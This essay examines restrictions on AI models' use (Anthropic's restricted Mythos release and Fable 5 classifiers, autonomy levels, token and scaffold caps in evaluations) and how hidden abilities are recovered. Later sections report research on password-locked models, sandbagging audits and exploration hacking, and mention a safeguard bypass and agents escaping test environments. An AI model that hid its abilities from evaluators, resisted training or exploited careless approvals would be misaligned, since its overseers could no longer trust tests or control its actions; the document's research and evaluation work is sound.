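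Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that criminals use a public model for 1,000 attempted break-ins a year and 1% succeed, for a total of 10. A new model would succeed 4% of the time. If its developer releases it to everyone, the total rises to 40. If the developer gives it only to vetted organisations, criminals might still use it for 50 attempts through stolen accounts and use the old model for the other 950. That comes to about 12 break-ins, so harm hardly rises even though the best model is four times as effective. The benefit disappears if the restriction fails or a competitor releases an equally good model.

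### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without user involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on tools. An agent with only a calculator that runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. One with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Withholding tools and requiring approvals are therefore separate ways to reduce an agent's opportunities.

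Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each defined by the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request for a research report on generative AI use in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads. The agent suggests searches or summarises a page, and acts only when the user asks. |
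| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan together and divide the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for advice along the way. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential step. |
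| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision. The user can read its log and switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for expert work where mistakes are costly, and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh its benefits, but that it could be justified in a sandbox.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it stays within that level. An outside body, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, it would have to renew the certificate.

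To find an agent's autonomy level, testers would first let it work alone, then add user help in stages until it reached a set success rate. This partly ties autonomy back to capability. An agent would get a low level if its developer made it stop for approval, but also if it was too weak to finish alone. A better model would remove the weakness but not the approval rule.

Approval rules work best against an agent's own mistakes, if the user pays attention. Feng and colleagues warn that users may start approving requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could take advantage of this. The rules do much less to stop a user who wants the harmful result. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that can earn money by itself about as risky as one that can do so after a single click. Preventing deliberate misuse therefore depends more on controlling who can use the model and what they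 can ask it to do.

### What a limit contributes to safety

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that safe development depends on the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely (safety progress), to track and forecast how much risk a development involves (risk evaluation), and to steer or hold back development when safety requires it (capability restraint). Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

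A run-time limit does little for capability restraint, since training can continue. It helps safety progress more, since researchers can study a model that would be unsafe to release, and other people get time to prepare for it. It could help or hurt risk evaluation. A small group of supervised users can show the developer how a model behaves in real work, but outsiders who see only the restricted version may underestimate the model.

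Time gained is useful only if people do something with it. Carlsmith estimates how much an idealised pause in development would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile, assuming that safe superintelligence would end both ordinary deaths and other threats to civilisation. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1% a year. On those figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could achieve this for at least a few years.

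A run-time limit can be judged the same way, by comparing what legitimate users lose each month with how much the danger falls. Carlsmith also points out that a developer who slows down alone will fall behind once it has used up its lead over competitors. A company that restricts access to its best model faces a similar deadline, because its competitors may soon offer the same ability.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

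Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's coding and reasoning skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered these organisations and later participants up to $100 million in free use.

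Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It restricted how independently the model worked much less. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

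Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and expected nearly 3,900 of the serious flaws it found to be genuine. It had reported 530 to the maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 2% of the expected total. Anthropic noted that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws and that it had probably missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

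The backlog later grew. The security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

These figures understate how effective the programme was. Many of the findings were unconfirmed, since people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by October, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Still, the record shows how little of the available time went into finished repairs to open-source code.

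None of these counts measures what the restriction achieved, because defenders could have found the same flaws after a general release. The restriction kept the model away from attackers in the meantime, but nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented.

### How access changed

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, while others were still waiting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was also vetting security researchers before giving them certain models. Such schemes let a private company decide whose systems get the best protection first.

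A week later, Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When somebody asked Fable 5 for help with hacking, or with most topics in biology and chemistry, a less capable model answered instead. Most people could therefore use the new model for ordinary work without access to its most dangerous skills.

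From August, business customers could also have Mythos 5 scan their own code for flaws. They received a list of findings and suggested patches but could not ask the model other questions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is much less risky than direct access, which a malicious user could exploit by steering the model towards an attack. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing membership with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

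The model's abilities kept improving during these changes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that this version scored 76% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 62% for Mythos 5.1. On a second test, of whether a model can rediscover known flaws, the score rose from 78% to 90%. Mythos 5.2 is still available only to vetted organisations. As supporters of this position would expect, restricting access to one version after another did not stop Anthropic from building a stronger one.

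### What happens if a limit fails

The main objection is that such limits protect people only while they work. In the invented example, break-ins rise from about 12 to 40 as soon as criminals can fully use the better model. Safeguards can also fail without anyone stealing the weights. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5 because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

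The bypass seems to have given attackers little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that a new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. However, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubts that any developer can currently make safeguards that nobody can get around. Physical and network barriers are not perfect either, and some AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026.

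A limit that works as intended can also lose its value if other companies release comparable models without one. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders 8 to 14 months from the April announcement.

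Supporters reply that even a temporary limit can have lasting benefits if people use the time to build defences. Once users install a patch for a software flaw, it protects them from that flaw whichever models attackers have later. But stronger models may find subtler flaws, and programmers keep writing new code, so one round of repairs is not enough.

The shortage of people to check and repair code also limits the benefit of extra time. During three weeks in May, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general release, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks this went faster than the open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code. A longer restriction on the strongest model would do little for volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle. Money and staff would help more, and in August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits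 for groups securing open-source software.

Limits might also create false confidence. If a restricted model causes no trouble for a year, officials may conclude that it was never dangerous and put off preparing for the next one. Carlsmith worries that an overhang could catch society unprepared. Glasswing shows one way to reduce this risk. Anthropic publicised what Mythos Preview could do if unrestricted, which gave software companies a reason to act.

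In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, Fable 5 made no progress with its safeguards on, although it was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. Results from the restricted version alone would have given a very different impression of the model's hacking ability.

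## How much capability run-time limits conceal

Anthropic built Fable 5's safeguards to block particular skills, so the model's lack of progress on hacking tests is an extreme case. Most run-time limits are less targeted. They stop a model early, take away some of its tools or leave it with a basic scaffold. Evaluators impose similar limits during tests, often just to save money, and have varied them to measure how much ability each one hides. A tight token budget can hide a lot of ability in work such as hacking, where an agent can check its own progress. Swapping one well-equipped scaffold for another usually matters much less. Taking tools away matters only if the task depends on them and the agent has no substitute.

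### Larger budgets for hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has published the most detailed evidence on token budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes experiments AISI ran with Irregular, a security company. AISI gave older and newer models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a set of private hacking tasks. No model can read that much text at once, so a software tool condensed earlier parts of the attempt as the model worked.

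The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, many of which had stopped making progress early.

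Even with the larger budget, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluators' costs still add up because they run many tasks several times each. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon at an 80% success rate. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

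The 14-hour figure is uncertain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the longest task in the collection took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took 8 hours or more. The estimate therefore probably relies on extending a fitted curve past the longest task. In May, AISI considered success rates without the cap too high to calculate time horizons.

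The cap also doesn't hold every model back on these tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget couldn't have improved its score on them. A larger budget did help on a harder test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens, but a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with a budget of up to 100 million.

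### Why a fixed cap makes growth look slower

Longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time the task takes a skilled person. Tokens rose with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend.

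A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. As models improve, more of the tasks they could finish lie beyond the cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs 1 million tokens for each hour of human work and the test stops at 2.5 million. Four successive models could finish tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours if the test let them continue. Their measured horizons would be 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5 hours, so progress would seem to have stopped even though ability doubled each time.

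Real tests don't have such a sharp cut-off, because tasks of the same length need different numbers of tokens and newer models often need fewer. Under a token limit, the measured trend therefore keeps rising, but too slowly. When AISI tested models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents…* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Both are shorter than AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, which covered models since late 2024 and came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend.

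AISI knew that its 2.5-million-token cap understated what models could do, but kept it to compare models under the same conditions. If newer models make better use of a large token budget, however, the cap hides more of their ability than it does of older models' ability.

AISI's full paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. At large budgets, newer models usually solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

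Other published estimates may have the same bias. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that two leading models with a budget of 2 million tokens could complete hacking tasks of about three hours half the time, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's results suggest that a larger budget would raise that figure.

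### Where extra tokens add little

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones. The table shows the average gain from the larger budgets across six models. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
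| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model that answers a medical question without tools is unlikely to detect an error in its answer, however many tokens it uses.

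The gains in software are small for a different reason, which is that evaluators already allow large budgets for that work. When AISI measured the gain from 1 million tokens to 10 million instead, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. A tight cap would therefore hide a good deal of programming ability, while a cap of 10 million tokens would hide much less. Similarly, when METR raised one coding agent's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the agent's time horizon barely changed. Very long projects may be an exception. On MirrorCode, a test in which models write their own versions of existing programs, one recent model got further than its predecessors by using as many as a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

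On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A larger token budget would probably not have helped, though a better scaffold might have.

The rules of the test also account for some of the gains. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half the runs, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Few users could tell a model whether it had answered a difficult research question correctly, although a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and all the runs on these five benchmarks used the same simple scaffold.

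When extra tokens do keep helping, the gains shrink. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. These problems have no known best answer, so the researchers could track how each agent's best solution improved. They compared solutions using Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

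Their yardstick was an agent that starts afresh each time and keeps its best result. Suppose it makes *n* independent attempts and a rival makes *m*. Each of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are *n* to *m* in the first agent's favour. Its lead in Elo points is

400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*),

which comes to 400 points for ten times as many attempts.

All four agents kept improving up to the full budget. At first, several gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. By the end, all four averaged gains of less than 400 points per tenfold increase across the problems, so a fresh start would have been a better use of the tokens.

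On a packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions and kept the best result. This beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. Those margins imply that the three sessions would produce the better solution about 82% of the time against the long session and 89% against the ten short ones. A cap on the length of each run may therefore hide little capability if users can start several runs and each is long enough to make progress.

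### Choosing a different scaffold

Companies put a lot of work into the scaffolds they sell for programming, so testing a model with a plain one might miss some of what it can do. In February 2026, METR compared two commercial scaffolds with its own. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, which is little more than the basic scaffold loop. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

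Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, produced a significant improvement. METR recalculated the time horizons from many random resamples of its results. The time horizon was longer with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and longer with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%.

METR tested the agents working alone, whereas most people who use Claude Code and Codex check in often. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user. METR thinks better prompts might have helped moderately, but it doubts that a version of GPT-5 built for Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon.

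Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026) also found small differences in success between scaffolds. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. However, some model-scaffold combinations used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. With a tight token budget, an inefficient scaffold could therefore hide much more ability than these success rates suggest.

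*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with Terminus-2, a basic scaffold made for Terminal-Bench, and found that much of Codex's advantage came from working faster. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, but most of that gap closed when the limits were up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

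Under the standard limits, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now sets time, processor and memory limits at levels that should not affect scores. Faulty tasks can also distort comparisons. After Buchanan and colleagues helped repair 28 tasks in an earlier version, some agents' scores changed by up to 12 points, so a gap of a few points between two scaffolds may mean very little.

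*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger differences on GAIA, which tests general assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds with more structure. One divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other wrote a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder of two sets of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% correctly with the planner, actor and rater, and 56% with ReAct.

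That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the structured scaffolds may have partly made up for that. ReAct also had a web browser that the model had to operate, while the other scaffolds had a web-search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical analysis, the two structured scaffolds gave Opus similar advantages over ReAct, so their shared tools could explain much of the gap.

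GPT-5.5's score varied by only 4 to 6 points across the same scaffolds. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model depended on it as much as the other Anthropic models did. A plain scaffold can therefore still hide a good deal of capability in some strong models.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, to compare the best models in a basic ReAct scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built. In late 2024, the developers' scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, and AISI isn't sure why. Scaffolds may have become less useful, scores may have approached the benchmark's ceiling, or developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the newest models, in which case the gap could widen again.

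### Taking tools away

Removing tools sometimes makes little difference because the remaining ones can do the same work. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) limited Claude Code and Codex to a single tool for running code and tested them on 100 SWE-bench tasks and a set of computing tasks. Success rates changed by less than 3 percentage points. The main effect was on cost, which ranged from about 25% lower to 14% higher.

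The agents lost very little, since a tool that runs code can also read, search and edit files. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from 2024 scored 10.7 points higher with purpose-built tools than with a plain command line. Newer models seem to need such tools less.

Some agents use tools they don't need. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two small agents that answer questions about images and can write code to process them. In one example, an agent was asked what material a glove in a photograph was made of. It wrote code that only displayed the photograph again, then answered.

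When Guo and colleagues forbade tools, most scores changed little and some rose. They also trained a similar model that had never used tools. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93% could also be solved by DeepEyesV2 without tools, this other model, or both. For Thyme, the figure was 96%. But some scores clearly fell without tools, such as DeepEyesV2's on one benchmark of real-world images (from 41.5 to 33.1) and on questions about charts (from 88.1 to 83.3).

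Removing tools can even raise the average score. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed tool descriptions and usage instructions from two scaffolds, then tested two models on mathematics and science questions. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons with the ZeroClaw scaffold but rose in three of four with OpenCode.

Without tools, a model can have a higher average score but solve fewer different problems. In OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 attempted each of 30 competition problems four times with tools and four times without. It got 104 of 120 attempts right with tools and 116 of 120 without, but it solved all 30 problems at least once with tools and only 29 without. A difference of one problem is weak evidence, but the distinction between average accuracy and problems solved at least once matters for measuring latent capability, where the question is whether a model can solve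 a problem at all.

In the same study, a model called Qwen answered 159 of 198 science questions correctly when working alone without tools. It did worse overall in each of three scaffolds, but in each one it solved 8 to 13 questions that it had missed alone. Some of these successes probably came from chance, since any second attempt will solve a few problems that the first one missed. Still, a tester who reported only the best average score would have missed some of what Qwen could do.

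Cursor, which makes a coding agent, came closest to testing a real sandbox when it blocked most internet access and hid the code's revision history. This cut scores on one programming benchmark by up to 9.1 points, apparently because agents could no longer look up the answers.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies that found small effects mostly compared well-equipped agents. METR's scaffolds and the commercial ones all let the model run code, see the result and try again, with a budget of at least 8 million tokens. Under those conditions a capable model can work out most of the remaining steps itself, so a more elaborate scaffold adds little. Differences in efficiency affect the score mainly when time or tokens run short, as they did for GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2.

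The tool-removal studies used tasks that a model could do without the missing tools. A model can solve a competition problem by reasoning, or describe a photograph it can already see. But The Last Ones requires sending commands to a network, so if a tester took away the command line, the score would fall to zero however capable the model was.

The budget studies varied how much work an agent could do before it had to stop, and skill cannot fully make up for a low limit. A 20-hour attack requires running many commands and reading a lot of output, so an agent that stops after a tenth of the work cannot finish. Sceptics of a large scaffolding overhang are therefore right that better scaffolds often add little to a good programming agent, and AISI is also right that a small budget can make the longest task an agent can manage seem much shorter than it is.

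A model tested in a chat window with a small token budget could look far weaker than it would as an agent. Testers would get a much better estimate of its capability by giving it a command line and tens of millions of tokens, even with a simple scaffold.

### From test caps to real limits

None of these experiments measured a limit that a developer had imposed on an agent in ordinary use. A token cap in a test is only a stand-in for a sandbox or an approval rule, and it approximates some limits better than others.

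A sandbox doesn't necessarily hide much capability. AISI found long time horizons in self-contained test environments, so agents can display advanced hacking skills without access to the outside world. How much skill they show depends on the tools and budget they have inside the sandbox. A sandbox hides more when a task depends on outside resources, such as current information from the web or another organisation's computers.

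An approval rule can act like a cap on steps. Irregular let its agents take up to 1,000 turns on a hacking task. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each turn, 1,000 approvals would take more than eight hours. Few users would have the patience, so most long tasks would end early. But a reviewer who spots mistakes might help an agent complete a task it would have failed alone. The budget studies include no reviewer, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

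The measured gaps are also incomplete, because AISI used simple scaffolds and did not retrain the models in any of its budget tests. Fine-tuning might bring out more ability than extra tokens alone.

A gap at one date is no evidence about whether a limit slowed later growth. AISI found the 60% difference in trend by testing the same models at two budgets. Its choice of budget did not affect how developers trained the models, so it could change only how fast their abilities appeared to grow.

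To find out whether a developer's own cap slows capability growth, researchers would have to compare models trained under different caps, testing them all with the same generous budget.

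## How readily suppressed ability comes back

When a model fails a task even with good tools and a large budget, the score alone doesn't show whether the ability is missing or suppressed. A little training can bring back a suppressed ability, but the model would have to learn a missing one.

Evaluators can try to tell whether an ability is suppressed or absent by training the model on the task and watching how fast it improves. To test this method, researchers have built models with a hidden ability of known size.

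### Hiding an ability on purpose

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models trained to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password measures how much ability there is to recover, and the researchers tried to reach that score without the password.

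In the programming test, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. Other tests covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what was wrong with code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program.

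The recovery also spread. Training on one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor examples worked less well. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but did not regain its full ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model. On the code-explanation task, the locked model remained well short of its full ability even with good reference answers, probably because it could not imitate them well.

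Reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model's first attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo if fine-tuning makes only shallow changes. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that learned to apply simple functions to strings of digits. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover as models locked afterwards, but the number was still small. A hidden ability that arose naturally might also be harder to recover than a planted one, because the researchers had trained their models to do well when they were given the password.

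In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) suppressed models' abilities with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen material and was meant to be harder to undo than password-locking. They tried to restore the abilities through prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adjusts the internal activity directly while the model runs. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts restored the ability of both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering did not. In programming, only fine-tuning restored the circuit-broken model's ability.

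Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can, though combining techniques also seemed to help. The likely reason is that prompting works only if someone finds the right wording, whereas fine-tuning can change the weights that produce the poor answers.

### Models that underperform on purpose

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding an ability. An evaluator usually doesn't, and has to consider sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a blind trial in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), for which one team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that imitated a weaker model. The other three were honest, though some had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

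A second team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models of sandbagging and named one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. One of the honest models was a small public model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The evaluators expected a model of its padded size to perform better, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

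The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. After fine-tuning on a single correct answer, one sandbagger improved sharply on several tests, which exposed it. The team also cleared an honest model but lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five. The other sandbagger held back only on hacking tasks, which the team ran out of time to train on. Later analysis found that training on one example would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points.

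Restoring performance was easier than proving that a model had held back. Training on one example raised the science test score of an honest model, which was not holding back, by 10 points. In tic-tac-toe, one example taught most models something new and took them close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. Even the 35-point gain overstated how much that sandbagger had held back, since the password raised its score by only 13 points.

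Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers remove any sandbagging by training models on tasks like those in the test. Training on other tasks is less reliable, because it helped with the model that underperformed broadly but did not work against selective sandbagging.

How readily ability comes back also depends on the type of training used to restore it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do badly on selected programming and biology tasks, then tried to restore their performance. Reinforcement learning failed on the models trained most strongly to underperform, because it can reinforce only the good answers that a model produces. Fine-tuning on correct examples restored performance in about 10 steps in biology and 100 in programming. An evaluator who tried only reinforcement learning would have wrongly concluded that these models lacked the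 ability. However, Jang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may not have complete correct examples for the tasks that worry them most.

### When a failed attempt is evidence of absence

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the conditions that must hold before a failed attempt to elicit an ability supports the claim that a model is safe. It treats elicitation as a way to set an upper limit on what a model will do in use. The conditions depend on whether the concern is that people will bring out the ability or that the model will show it unprompted.

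If the concern is that people will misuse the model, the testers must be at least as skilled and well resourced as anyone likely to do so. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. Once the weights are published, no team of testers can match everyone who will later work on the model.

If the concern is that the model does badly in tests and better in use, fine-tuning gives a reliable limit only under three conditions:

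1. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it must also hold back on the training tasks, or there is nothing to correct. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. A model that holds back only on colluding with other AI systems escapes correction if that task falls in the test half.
2. The training must penalise underperformance. Copying human examples may not do this if the model has a better method of its own. Redwood Research cites agents that checked their score about eight times as often as human experts on the same research tasks, so a model trained to imitate the experts might do worse.
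3. The training must remove the underperformance that it penalises. It may fail to do so if there are too few examples, or if the model never tries the good answers that reinforcement learning would reward.

Each method of recovering a planted ability failed in at least one experiment. Training on other tasks did not expose the selective sandbagger, Llama 7B's answers were too weak to bring out the locked model's full ability, and reinforcement learning did not improve some of Jang and colleagues' models.

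An evaluator can rely less on these conditions if there is good reason to think the model isn't sandbagging. For example, its scores might follow the trend set by earlier models, or it might be unable to work out how to sandbag. When Redwood Research published its analysis, the author doubted that models could hold back on particular tests. There is less reason for that doubt now that Jang and colleagues have found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation.

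Developers can check their methods for recovering suppressed abilities by planting an ability in a copy of their own model and trying to recover it. This shows whether a method can restore performance the developer has already seen, but not whether it would find an ability nobody has observed, because then there is no known score to aim for.

### Abilities a model never learned

If developers leave a subject out of pretraining, the model may have little ability in that subject to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the training data and others on a version without text on areas of biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They then tested the models on relatively harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The models trained on the filtered data did about as well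 as the others on unrelated subjects, but scored no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject. The models resisted recovery for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

A second comparison better distinguishes suppression from ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on general encyclopedia text unrelated to the missing biology. Circuit-broken models soon improved on the biology questions, while filtered models did not. The general text could hardly have taught the missing facts, so the circuit-broken models must already have had them.

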